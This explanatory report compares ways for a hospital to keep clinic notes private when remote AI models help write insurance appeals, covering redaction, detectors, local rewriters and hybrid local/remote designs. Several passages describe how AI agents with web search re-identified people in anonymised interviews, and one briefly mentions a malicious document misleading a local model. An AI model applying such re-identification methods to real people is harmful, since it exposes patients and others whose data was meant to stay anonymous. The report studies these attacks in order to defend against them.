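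### One paragraph of the appeal

The table follows an invented paragraph from the clinic notes to the remote model and back.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| In the clinic notes | Helen Marsh (born 4 May 1961) of Alderton started methotrexate on 12 January 2026 under Dr Osei and stopped on 20 April because of mouth ulcers. Sulfasalazine, started on 1 May, had not reduced the swelling in her hands by 14 August. |
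| Sent to the remote model | Patient A (born Date A) of Town A started methotrexate on 6 December 2025 under Doctor A and stopped on 14 March because of mouth ulcers. Sulfasalazine, started on 25 March, had not reduced the swelling in her hands by 8 July. |
| Remote model's draft | Patient A has tried both required drugs. Methotrexate caused mouth ulcers, and 15 weeks of sulfasalazine, from 25 March to 8 July, did not reduce the swelling in her hands. |
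| In the finished letter | Helen Marsh has tried both required drugs. Methotrexate caused mouth ulcers, and 15 weeks of sulfasalazine, from 1 May to 14 August, did not reduce the swelling in her hands. |

A detector on the hospital's computers marks the names, the town and the dates. The harness replaces each one with a stand-in and records the pair in a list that never leaves the hospital. It moves every treatment date back by 37 days, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them, so the remote model can still check whether the patient took each drug for long enough. The drug names and the mouth ulcers stay in the text because the argument depends on them. When the remote model returns its draft, the harness uses the list to put the originals back.

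An agent's harness has to clean each tool result before adding it to the context and use the same stand-ins in all 40 calls, or the model may treat one patient as two. It also has to put real names back into the model's requests, for example by replacing "Patient A" with the patient's name before it searches the hospital's records for blood results.

Restoring the originals can fail when the model rephrases a stand-in. If the draft says "since early spring" instead of "since 25 March", the harness finds no stand-in to replace, and the letter goes out with the wrong season. The hospital can instruct the model to write every date in full and have the harness reject drafts that contain relative dates or unknown stand-ins. Date shifting can also be undone if the detector misses one copy of a date and shifts another, because anyone who compares the two can work out the shift for the whole file.

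### How much the detectors find

The simplest detectors use fixed patterns, such as a rule that matches anything shaped like a phone number. Trained name recognisers learn from annotated text to label words as names, places or dates. A general language model can also list the identifying details in a note if prompted to.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a language model that the company adapted to label text. It reads a text in one pass and assigns words to eight categories, such as private person, address or password. OpenAI (2025) described it as an in-house tool for masking personal information in training data, and the company released it for anyone to download in April 2026. At 1.5 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a laptop.

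Recall is the share of identifying details that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are identifying details. In the model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic test set in six languages.

A recall of 98% leaves 200 out of every 10,000 identifying items in the text. If the notes for one appeal contain 40 such items, the hospital processes 10,000 items in 250 appeals, which is less than two weeks' work. If the misses were independent, about 55% of appeals would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). But misses probably cluster in files with unusual names, so fewer patients would be affected, each more seriously.

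Recall on synthetic text is also a poor predictor of recall on clinic notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared detectors on 889 identifying items in intensive-care nursing notes, 29,023 in discharge summaries and 2,976 in synthetic medical search queries. The notes and summaries come from a real hospital, with realistic fakes replacing the patients' details. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets.

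| Detector | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| deid (patterns and name lists) | 97.3% (72.6%) | 92.1% (95.8%) | 85.9% (94.7%) |
| Philter (patterns and word lists) | 91.5% (6.7%) | 99.4% (72.5%) | 96.7% (93.6%) |
| Stanford/Penn (trained recogniser) | 96.1% (63.6%) | 73.8% (98.3%) | 99.7% (97.7%) |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% (59.2%) | 28.8% (96.4%) | 70.2% (96.7%) |
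| Patterns and a local language model | 96.5% (83.2%) | 94.0% (99.3%) | 99.6% (99.6%) |
| The same with a clinical name recogniser | 98.9% (54.3%) | 95.3% (95.9%) | 99.7% (96.7%) |

Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of the items in the nursing notes, probably in part because it counts dates as private only when they identify a person, whereas HIPAA's list of identifiers includes ordinary treatment dates. Terse notes also give it little context. In OpenAI's own tests, it found 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number" came just before them, and 31.8% when the number appeared alone. For dates, the share found fell from 89.4% to 22.0%.

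Training the tool on local examples may help a great deal. On SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, OpenAI raised the tool's recall from 79.5% to 96.0% by training it on a tenth of the available examples. The company describes the tool as an aid to sending less data and warns that it does not guarantee anonymity.

The last two rows of the table show Burkin's own software, which had an advantage over the rival tools. An AI assistant wrote the examples in its prompt, based on fictional versions of items the software had missed in other notes from the same collection. The rival tools ran without any adjustment, though deid had a similar advantage on the nursing notes because its makers developed it on those notes. Burkin also counted an item as found if the detector marked any part of it. Philter marked at least part of 99.4% of the items in the discharge summaries but only 83.3%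 of their characters, so part of a name or address could remain.

The results suggest that a hospital can clean its notes with modest equipment. The language model in Burkin's software, Google's Gemma 4 26B, ran on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary. Adding the clinical name recogniser cut the missed items in the nursing notes from 31 to 10, but nearly half of what the combination removed was not sensitive. Asking the language model to double-check its findings was a mistake, because it threw out about a quarter of the genuine ones.

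Patterns alone are too weak for free text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that they found 25.7% of the sensitive items in an earlier test on Burkin's nursing notes and 57.4% in children's cancer notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% in the cancer notes, but a hospital using it would be sending the original notes to a remote model to clean them. Trained recognisers are faster than general language models and can be just as accurate. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) measured a recall of 99% on clinical notes for BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, and 94% to 96% for general models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The clinical version of BERT was more than five times as fast as the largest general model.

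Removing too much text also does damage. Many diseases are named after doctors, and software can mistake them for people's names. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) found that Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, which combines patterns with a name recogniser, removed 39.6% of such medical terms, and a tool called OpenMed removed 61.9%. If the patient had Felty's syndrome, a complication of rheumatoid arthritis, the software might delete the diagnosis, which is the strongest argument in the appeal.

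The hospital already knows the patient's name, birth date, address and member number, so its software can search the notes for those exact strings and common variants of them. The benefit of this search was not measured in these tests. Burkin's software includes the feature, but the notes it was tested on came without matching patient records. The search cannot find details that are missing from the record, such as the name of a neighbour who drives the patient to the clinic.

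### Who is recognisable from what is left

A disease, a town and a month can together identify a patient even when the name is removed. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, a town of 30,000 has about three people with it, and probably only one of them started a new treatment in a given month. Mentioning rheumatoid arthritis is much safer, since the same town would have well over a hundred patients. Ordinary facts can also identify people when combined. A study from 2000 estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth single out about 87% of Americans.

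Language models with web search make such combinations easier to exploit. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews about work, based on what real people had published about themselves, and removed the names. They then told agents to identify the people. The five best setups, two of them with open-weight models, named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Without search, three open-weight models could still name 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

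Redaction made interview subjects only slightly harder to identify. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask the remaining names and places in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters. The identifying details were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

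Those 143 people were a selected group with a public presence, so the 85.3% doesn't apply to patients in general. In a separate test on 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Neither figure comes from clinic notes. Most patients publish little about their illness, but one who has appeared in a local newspaper or raised money online for treatment is at more risk. A provider bound by contract has little reason to try to identify patients, but a thief who copied its stored data could do so with an open-weight model, which has no provider to refuse the request.

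More thorough rewriting protects people better but removes more of the content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports tests on 53 real interviews with people whom researchers had already identified. After Presidio had processed the interviews, three attacking models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the people. The paper's own system, AURA, looks for any detail that could lead to the person, replaces it with something vaguer and tests several versions before choosing one. When an open-weight Qwen model did the rewriting, the attackers identified 2, 2 and 7 people. The rewritten interviews kept 76% of the information an analyst would want, compared with 96% after Presidio.

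AURA finds the risky details by giving the original text to a model with web search. A hospital could not copy this setup directly, because that is the kind of disclosure it wants to avoid. It would have to run that step on its own machines without the searches, which might weaken the protection.

### Random noise in place of words

AURA offers no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does, by adding randomness to limit what anyone can infer from the result. In its word-level form, software replaces words at random so that, for any two original words *x* and *x′* and any output word *y*,

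P(*y* | *x*) ≤ e^ε · P(*y* | *x′*)

If ε is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely whatever the original word was, so it reveals almost nothing about that word. The simplest scheme keeps a word with probability e^ε / (e^ε + *V* − 1), where *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, and otherwise replaces it with another word chosen at random.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ε = 10, this scheme keeps each word about 31% of the time, so the chance that a drug's name, the month it started and the reason it failed all survive is about 3%. Even so, the privacy guarantee is weak, because an output can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under one original word as under another. The ε values of the words in a text add up, so a longer text has a weaker guarantee.

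More refined schemes use a language model to choose replacements that fit the sentence. Li and colleagues tested one of these, DP-MLM, on the same 53 interviews. At ε = 10 the attackers identified nobody, but the text kept none of the useful information. At ε = 140 it kept 59%, and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. No setting preserved as much useful information as AURA did. Random replacement makes even less sense for an appeal, because swapping one drug for another is the kind of error the hospital wanted a better model to avoid.

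### Sending a different question

The hospital can also have a local model write a new question that leaves out what the remote model does not need. This is more flexible than deleting items by category, but the result depends on how well a small model chooses what to leave out.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses the local model twice. The local model first turns the user's request into a prompt meant to leave out private details, and after the remote model replies, it combines the reply with the original request. The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the remote one, on 237 real requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Most of the requests involved job applications, financial information or quoted emails. On average, 7.5% of the private items in a request reached the remote model.

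An AI judge scored the answers against the original ChatGPT responses. GPT-4o mini scored 88.2 with the full requests and 77.2 with redacted ones, PAPILLON scored 85.5, and Llama scored 81.5 by itself. Plain redaction therefore did worse than using Llama alone. PAPILLON beat Llama alone by only four points, and human raters agreed with the judge on just 65% to 71% of comparisons. Some rewritten prompts left out the user's task. For example, one user wanted an email rewritten, but the remote model received a question about cheap transport.

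*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a local model trained to choose better what to send. The training starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting, which cover such things as who sends it, to whom and for what purpose. A peanut allergy belongs in a question about snacks for a hike but not in a request for a script that renames files. In the appeal, the two failed drugs belong in the question and the past depression does not, though Presidio would catch neither.

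During training, the model earned a reward for each rewrite:

- −1 if the rewrite revealed any private detail that the task did not need
- otherwise *ρ*^α · *L*, where *ρ* is the share of needed details that it kept, α is a number between 0 and 1, and *L* falls below 1 if the rewrite is too long

With α = 0.5, a rewrite of the right length that kept three of four needed details would receive a reward of about 0.87. One leaked detail would reduce the reward to zero, however useful the rest was.

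For the hardest test, the researchers added irrelevant private details to medical exam questions. GPT-4o was the remote model. In the runs below, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer for PAPILLON and the trained rewriter, while GPT-4o answered the masked questions directly.

| What GPT-4o received | Questions that leaked an unneeded detail | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full question | All | 79.5% |
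| The question after masking by Presidio | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON's rewrite | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| The trained model's rewrite | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| Nothing (Llama answered alone) | None | 60.7% |

The trained rewriter closed only about a third of the 19-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o. Its rewrites kept 71% of the details needed for the answer, and a missing symptom can change a diagnosis. PAPILLON made Llama's answers worse. On everyday requests the trained rewriter did much better. Its answers were at least as good as GPT-4o's in 94.3% of cases, compared with 87.2% for Llama alone. The trained rewriter leaked an unneeded detail in 8.0% of these requests, and Presidio in 89.6%.

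These leakage rates count details that software could match to the original. When Huang and colleagues asked another AI model to look for subtler leaks, it found at least one in 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites, most often a combination of remaining details that could identify someone. The rewriter also invented private details in 6.6% of its rewrites, which could put a false fact into an appeal letter. The models in both studies are now old. A hospital's current local model would probably write better questions, but also answer more of them correctly without help.

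Sometimes the purpose of a question is itself sensitive. If a health authority asks how to share out scarce medicine among hospitals, the request suggests an emergency even without names or numbers. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PriCon, a system that turns such a request into a different problem with the same solution.

Suppose the authority has *B* units of a medicine. Hospital *h* needs *d* units, has priority *w* and receives *x*. The authority wants to minimise the total of *w* · ℓ(*d* − *x*) over all hospitals without handing out more than *B* units, where ℓ measures the harm of a shortage. The local model turns this into the problem of finding the shortest route through a network with one layer per hospital. Each point in a layer is the number of units handed out so far, and each link has length *w* · ℓ(*d* − *x*) for the amount *x* it gives that hospital.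 The shortest route gives the best allocation.

The local model then describes the network as a problem of sending data between computers. The remote model returns a method for finding the route. The local model translates the method back and, on the hospital's machines, fills in the real numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming, and had the remote model guess the setting and the kind of calculation behind each request. With only names and numbers removed, its top guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. Hiding the real request among decoys cut this to 3% to 30%, and PriCon cut it to 0%. A person or a stronger model might guess better.

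Every method, including sending the tasks openly, solved all of them, so the test was too easy to show whether the disguise reduces quality. The disguise uses roughly four to five times as many tokens as an open request, and it works only for problems whose structure stays intact when translated. Wang and colleagues consider it less suitable for questions tied to their subject, such as the effects of a particular medicine, so it wouldn't help with an insurance appeal. It could help the same hospital schedule its operating theatres or plan a confidential merger of two wards.

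### Which work survives

Redaction does little harm to an answer that doesn't depend on who the person or company is. The insurer's rule concerns which drugs the patient took, for how long and why they failed, so replacing "Helen Marsh" with "Patient A" doesn't weaken the letter. Redaction also does little harm when the task is to check a contract for missing clauses, find a fault in a program after removing its passwords, or put a report into another format. In the invented test of 200 appeals, the remote agent worked from redacted notes, so its 80% success rate already includes any loss from redaction.

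Removing names harms the answer more when the task depends on public knowledge about the named party. A remote model can't tailor a job application to an employer whose name is missing, or use past court decisions about a company it can't identify. Details kept to make the answer good can also reveal who the party is. If a bank replaces a listed company's name in a valuation but keeps its exact revenue, anyone can look up the figure and identify the company.

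In other cases the question is about the sensitive detail itself. A psychiatrist who wants a second opinion on a patient's suicide risk has to send the history of self-harm, and a lawyer who wants advice on a confession has to send what the client confessed. Removing the names still helps, but it protects the person only if nobody recognises them from the story. A rare diagnosis may identify the patient and also determine the answer, so the hospital has to accept that risk or keep the question on its own machines.

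## Dividing one job between local and remote models

A job that depends on a detail too sensitive to send to a remote model usually has other parts that don't need it. An insurer's drug policy, for example, contains nothing about the patient, so a remote model can work out what the policy requires without reading any clinic notes. Hybrid schemes split the work between local and remote models, and they differ in which model directs the job and how much of the record the remote one receives.

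| Design | Who directs the work | What the remote model receives in the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by sensitivity | The model that the router picks | Everything or nothing |
| Local first | The local model, until it fails | Everything, but only for appeals the local model could not finish |
| Local lead, remote adviser | The local model | Questions that the local model writes |
| Remote planner, local execution | The remote model | The task and a short report on each step |

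### Routing whole requests by sensitivity

A router is software that decides which model handles a request. Routers began as a way to save money. FrugalGPT (2023) tries cheap models before expensive ones, and RouteLLM (2024) uses people's preferences between answers to learn when a cheap model is good enough. Both estimate how hard a request is, which has little to do with how sensitive it is. A question about a patient's unusual mix of symptoms is both hard and private, so a router built for difficulty would send it to the strongest model, which is usually remote.

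Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, ran such routers on 1.7 million real chat requests. RouteLLM, set to send half of ordinary requests to the stronger model, also sent it 19% of about 32,000 medical requests. If the stronger model had been remote and the weaker one local, about 6,200 of these would have left the local system. The count is rough because an AI judge picked out the medical requests, and only about 70% of its picks were right.

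A router built for privacy checks the content instead. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs on the user's own computer. It uses a name recogniser to mark people, places, diagnoses and similar items, then adds up a preset weight for each to get a risk score. It also checks for people's names and words such as "I", so "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" counts as private, while a question about which country Tokyo is in does not. A small classifier then chooses the remote model, the local model or a route that uses both.

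On the shared route, the software randomly replaces the sensitive items, much like the word-level noise described earlier. The remote model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and the local model uses that outline and the original prompt to write the answer. The test used 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, with small local models running on a laptop graphics card. GPT-4o was the remote model and also scored the answers from 1 to 10.

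| Method | Quality | Seconds per answer | Energy used by the laptop (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote only | 8.14 | 5.1 | 296 |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 | 687 |
| Noise on the marked items, no routing | 5.94 | 21.2 | 1,771 |
| Local only | 5.09 | 17.8 | 1,574 |

PRISM's average benefits from the general-knowledge questions, a quarter of the total, which can go to the remote model in full at no risk. The main results do not measure how much sensitive text leaked. The classifier's training formula rewards good answers and decisive choices but does not penalize exposing sensitive text. PRISM's noise is also as unsuitable for appeals as word-level noise, because it could replace one diagnosis with another.

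### Trying locally first

In a cascade, the local model attempts every job, and the remote model takes the ones it can't finish. In the appeal, the local agent might report finding no proof that the second drug failed, and the harness would then give the case to the remote agent.

The harness normally passes the whole request to the remote model, including the private parts. Hartmann, Tran and Kairouz (2024), in *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, had the local model write its own request for help instead of forwarding the data. On several datasets, this gave better results than the local model alone. *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning* (2024) trains a policy for when to pass a request on, based on privacy as well as cost and quality.

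*AgBench* (2026) measures how much sensitive material from a set of agent tasks reaches remote models. Of 527 sensitive items in the tasks' starting material, 76% appeared in the text sent to remote agents when they did all the work, and none did when local agents worked alone. Letting the local agent go first exposed less than having a remote agent direct it, because the local agent finished some tasks without help. Some tasks also failed before the local agent had shared anything, which may explain part of the reduction.

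The invented test of 200 appeals shows what a cascade would do for the hospital. The local agent failed on 56 appeals. It reported 14 of these failures itself, the reviewer caught 20, and nobody noticed the other 22. The remote agent succeeded on 24 of those 56 appeals, and a quarter of its failures were silent. We assume that both proportions hold for the appeals that the hospital passes on to the remote agent.

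| | Remote agent alone | Local first, passing on reported failures | Local first, passing on caught errors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals the remote agent receives | 200 | 14 | 34 |
| Correct appeals | 160 | 150 | 159 |
| Silent errors | 10 | 24 | 27 |

The hospital gets almost as many appeals right by exposing 17% of them as it would by exposing them all. But it has nearly three times as many silent errors, because the local agent can't pass on a mistake that nobody has noticed. A cascade therefore suits work in which mistakes are easy to see, such as code that can be tested. For appeals, the hospital would need better checks on the letters that the local agent considers finished.

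### A local model that asks for advice

The local model can keep control of a job and ask the remote one only about the hard parts. The rewritten questions described earlier work this way for single requests. This is harder with an agent, because the local model collects private details as it works and may accidentally include them in a question.

*PrivScope* (2026) studies this problem in medical appointment booking. A local controller plans the work, uses the tools, and queries a remote model for help finding a suitable provider. The controller's notes from earlier tasks contain the patient's exact address, calendar, insurance and past choices. These help it finish the booking, but the remote model doesn't need all of them to suggest clinics. In the appeal, a general question about treatment after two failed drugs could likewise reach the remote model with the patient's member number attached.

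A local model can also shorten and split every prompt before any of it leaves the institution. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing*, argues that shortening a prompt saves money and protects secrets at the same time, because a summary drops details that the task doesn't need. The system then sends each piece to one of four tiers, from free public services to the institution's own hardware, according to the risk that remains.

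The paper claims that an 8-billion-parameter model combined with a fixed scanner, which finds secrets by their shape, achieves the same result as a 70-billion-parameter model, with no leakage and 45% lower running costs. This would matter a great deal to a small institution, but it is a projection, and the paper reports no test of the combination. The measured results below are for synthetic secrets, and the last two models were tested only on long, untidy server logs containing company secrets.

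| Local model | Secrets that got through |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, all kinds of prompt | 420 of 3,250 (12.9%) |
| 30 billion parameters, server logs | 117 of 215 (54.4%) |
| 70 billion parameters, server logs | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| 8 billion parameters with a scanner | Not tested |

The 70-billion-parameter model reached 0% only in an exploratory trial with a single log. The 45% saving is the average reduction in text from the 7-billion-parameter model, which let through a third of the secrets in the server logs. That undermines the argument that shortening a prompt also protects the data in it.

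The projection is still plausible for access keys and network addresses, which have fixed formats. It offers little guidance on clinic notes, because no scanner can recognise a remark about past depression by its format. The cost savings are better supported. In one test, the local model found the cause of a fault in a long log and translated the relevant sentence, and the remote model only wrote the email about it. Processing 118 logs this way cost $0.16, compared with an estimated $6.71 for sending them whole.

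### A remote planner that never opens the record

The roles can also be reversed, with the stronger model directing the work and the local one reading the data. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman et al., 2025) tested two versions of this on questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. In the simpler version, Minion, the remote model has the question and the local model has the document, and they exchange messages until the remote one can answer.

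The improved version, MinionS, works in rounds:

1. The remote model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as finding the 2015 revenue.
2. The program runs on the local machine, where the local model carries out the instructions in parallel. For each piece it returns an answer with an explanation and a quotation, or nothing if the piece is irrelevant.
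3. The remote model combines the answers, and either finishes or writes another program.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Remote cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole document | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Minion | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | None |

The paper reports that MinionS recovers 97.9% of the remote model's performance at 18% of the cost, while Minion recovers 87%. These ratios of scores overstate what both versions add, because Llama alone already reaches 61% of GPT-4o's score. MinionS closes 95% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o, and Minion closes 66%. Small models did much worse with instructions that had several parts. Splitting such instructions into separate requests raised performance by 56 points in one experiment, which explains most of MinionS's design.

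Narayan and colleagues designed MinionS to cut costs and say they did not address privacy. The local model returns quotations from the document, so if the hospital used MinionS on clinic notes, the remote model would see fewer pages but would still see the passages that matter, including any names in them.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, add the missing protection and extend the design to agents. The remote model plans, and the local model sits between it and the data. Each step goes as follows:

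1. The remote model chooses an action, written with placeholders such as BALANCE or RENT in place of the real values.
2. Ordinary software on the local machine puts the real values back and runs the tool.
3. The local model reads the result, reduces it to a few key findings and says whether the step worked.
4. The local model proposes which parts of the findings to hide. Software checks that the proposal can be reversed, replaces those parts and sends the rest to the remote model.

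The local model only proposes what to hide, and software replaces those items using a list that can grow but never shrink. The software therefore keeps hiding every listed item, even if the local model later makes mistakes or a malicious document misleads it. Both models must agree that the job is finished before it ends, because the remote model has the whole plan but no real values, while the local model sees the values for the current step only.

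Placeholders also prevent an error that can occur when the software adds noise to the figures. Suppose the task is to subtract a rent of $1,000 from a balance of $1,234. If the software changes the figures to $980 and $1,500, the remote model may subtract them itself and get $520 instead of $234. With placeholders, it has to call the subtraction tool, which has the real numbers.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC with Qwen3-4B, a very small model, as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the remote one. The tasks were simulated airline and shop customer service, and 20 open-ended research questions from the GAIA test. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the share of sensitive items that reached the remote model in brackets.

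| Arrangement | Airline | Shop | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 49.3% | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Remote model alone, nothing hidden | 88.7% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| Remote model with pattern masking | 66.7% (49.9%) | 28.4% (51.5%) | 23.3% (15.1%) |
| PAPILLON adapted for agents | 54.7% (94.4%) | 39.8% (95.5%) | 35.0% (86.7%) |
| PRISM adapted for agents | 48.0% (56.4%) | 10.5% (55.3%) | 16.7% (47.0%) |
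| PAAC, nothing hidden | 84.7% | 89.8% | 58.3% |
| PAAC, strictest protection | 64.0% (15.7%) | 58.5% (16.2%) | 31.7% (20.0%) |

Hiding the data under the strictest setting lowered PAAC's score by 21 to 31 points. PAAC still beat the local model alone by a wide margin and leaked much less than the adapted versions of PAPILLON and PRISM. PAPILLON had let through only 7.5% of private items in its own test on single requests, but here the small model had to rewrite requests without breaking the tool calls that depended on them. Yuan and colleagues adapted both systems themselves, and the original developers might have done it better.

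The leakage rate counts only sensitive items in the user's request. In an appeal, most of the sensitive text arrives later, in the tool results, so the rate there could be quite different. The remote model can also see what kind of thing each placeholder stands for. As with redacted text, it can't use what it knows about anything hidden from it.

*PlanTwin* (2026) gives the remote planner an abstract copy of the local files and systems, and local software checks each planned step before carrying it out. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), the remote model writes a complete program, and a small local model answers questions about data that exist only once the program is running. If the program crashes, the remote model uses the error report to write a new program. Error reports can contain the data that caused the crash, such as a patient's name in a field that should hold a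 date, so a hospital should send only the type of error and the line where it happened.

### Labels that follow the data

A router can assess a chat request before any data goes to a remote model, but an agent's later calls include everything it has already read. Suppose the harness sends each step of the appeal to whichever model suits that step. The local model reads the clinic notes. The next step, correcting a date, looks harmless, so the harness sends it to the remote model along with the whole context, including the psychiatric history.

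The harness can prevent this by labelling data instead of judging steps. It labels each tool result as it arrives, and any text a model produces from labelled data gets the same label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which does something similar for agents' outgoing messages. It scans what the agent reads for sensitive records and stores them. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal allows trusted destinations and blocks untrusted ones. In doubtful cases, a separate model call compares the message with the stored records. In a hybrid scheme, the remote model is also a destination, so the harness has to apply the same check to every call to it.

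Under strict labelling, the clinic notes arrive after the third call, so everything from the fourth call on carries their label. The hospital could send only 3 of the 40 calls to the remote model and would have to run the rest of the appeal locally. To avoid this, the harness needs two contexts, one for each model, and a narrow, controlled way to pass facts from the local one to the remote one.

In the appeal, the work could then go like this.

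| Step | What the local model sees | What the remote model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The task, with Helen Marsh's name | The task, with "Patient A", and the list of tools |
| Open the denial notice | The whole notice | The drug and the insurer's reason for refusing |
| Fetch the insurer's policy | Nothing | The whole policy |
| Read the clinic notes | All dozen pages, including the depression | A short form with the two drugs, shifted dates and reasons for stopping |
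| Check the blood results | All the results | One line saying that inflammation was still high |
| Draft the letter | Nothing yet | Its own draft, with stand-ins |
| Check the letter | The letter with real names, beside the notes | A list of faults, with stand-ins |
| Submit | Nothing | Nothing |

A member of staff approves the last step. The form for the clinic notes has fixed fields, and software rejects anything that doesn't fit them, so the local model has nowhere to put the psychiatric history. If the harness sends a 300-token form in each of 37 calls, the remote model receives about 11,000 tokens about the notes, compared with 370,000 if the harness sends the full notes each time. A person can also read one short form before it goes out, which would be impractical with 37 long calls.

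This arrangement depends on the local model reading the notes correctly. If it puts the wrong stopping date on the form, the remote model will write a persuasive letter based on it. If the local model filled in 90% of the forms correctly, and its mistakes were unrelated to the remote model's, the remote agent's 80% success rate in the invented test would fall to 72%, no better than the local agent's. The break-even accuracy is probably a little below 90%, because some of the remote agent's own failures come from misreading notes. The hospital can measure the local model's accuracy by having staff check its forms for the 200 test appeals.

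### When the router chooses wrongly

A router that judges every call has many chances to make a mistake. If it recognises a sensitive context 99% of the time and its misses are independent, about 31% of appeals will have at least one of their 37 later calls wrongly sent to the remote model (1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 0.31). One such call is enough to expose the notes. Labels avoid this because the harness looks up where the text came from instead of classifying each call.

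Even correct routing has a drawback when the sensitive work is also the hardest. A case with a long psychiatric history and several failed treatments is probably harder to argue than a routine one, and a sensitivity router sends it to the weaker model. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a product in September 2026 that sends the confidential parts of an agent's task to a model on the user's Mac. Jon Staff, who leads its Mac and iPhone engineering, told Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, that confidential work is often where accuracy matters most. A remote planner helps with such cases because the stronger model still does the reasoning. But if the argument depends on the private details, the local model or a person has to do that reasoning.

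Local models can also be bad at judging when they need help, as with the 22 silent errors in the cascade example. A larger model from the same maker may make fewer of these errors but still make some. The hospital can use rules that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as sending every appeal with more than two failed drugs to the remote model after staff have approved what leaves the hospital.

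### When the route gives the topic away

Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that connects their staff to several models and keeps records for billing. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found at least six that can record who made each request and which model answered it without storing the text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. If a router chooses the model based on the text, the record of which model answered reveals something about the text.

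Chen measured how much routing decisions reveal about requests. RouteLLM sent medical requests to the stronger model 31 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of the same length, and requests about self-harm 19 points less often. One decision reveals little, but a series of them reveals more. After 20 requests, someone reading the log could tell a user who often asked medical questions from one who never did about 71% of the time. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, though Chen calls that an upper estimate. These medical results also rely on the AI judge's labels.

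RouteLLM and the other routers that Chen tested were not designed to protect sensitive data. A router that keeps sensitive requests local would reveal more, because its log shows which requests it classified as sensitive. Even if an employer stored none of its staff's questions, it could still see whose requests repeatedly went to the local model.

Chen tried several defences. Adjusting the router to send the same share of every topic to the stronger model removed the gap for single requests and lowered accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.2 points. But someone who saw many requests from the same person could still do somewhat better than guessing. This defence also needs accurate topic labels, and with a lightweight classifier about half of the gap remained. For the hospital, a simpler defence is to fix the route by type of work. If every appeal follows the same path, someone reading the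 log can learn only that an appeal was filed. The hospital should still protect the log as carefully as the notes.

An outside company that runs the router sees the request even when the router chooses the local model. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRoute, which chooses a model without letting the router's operator read the request. It uses secure multi-party computation, which splits each number into random-looking shares that add up to it. For example, 7 could become 52 and −45. The user and the router's operator each work on their own shares, and neither set reveals anything by itself.

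Choosing a model this way takes about 8 to 10 seconds per request, compared with 183 to 199 seconds for a straightforward version of the same technique. Most of the speedup comes from replacing one function in the router's small language model with a simpler one that runs much faster on shares. The router chose models nearly as well as an ordinary one. At 9 seconds each, 40 calls would add six minutes to an appeal, but the test covered requests of only up to 256 tokens, and an appeal's context reaches 54,000.

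PPRoute hides the request only from the router. The model the router picks still receives the readable text, so the hospital would need one of the other protections as well. If a hospital runs its own router, it has no outside operator to hide the request from, and PPRoute would add delay without any benefit.

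## Comparing the options for a given kind of work

Besides a local or a remote model, an institution can consider redaction, hybrid schemes and zero data retention (ZDR), or it can leave the work to its staff. The best option for a hospital's insurance appeals may be a poor one for its operating-theatre schedules, so the hospital should compare the options separately for each kind of work.

### Options that a law or contract rules out

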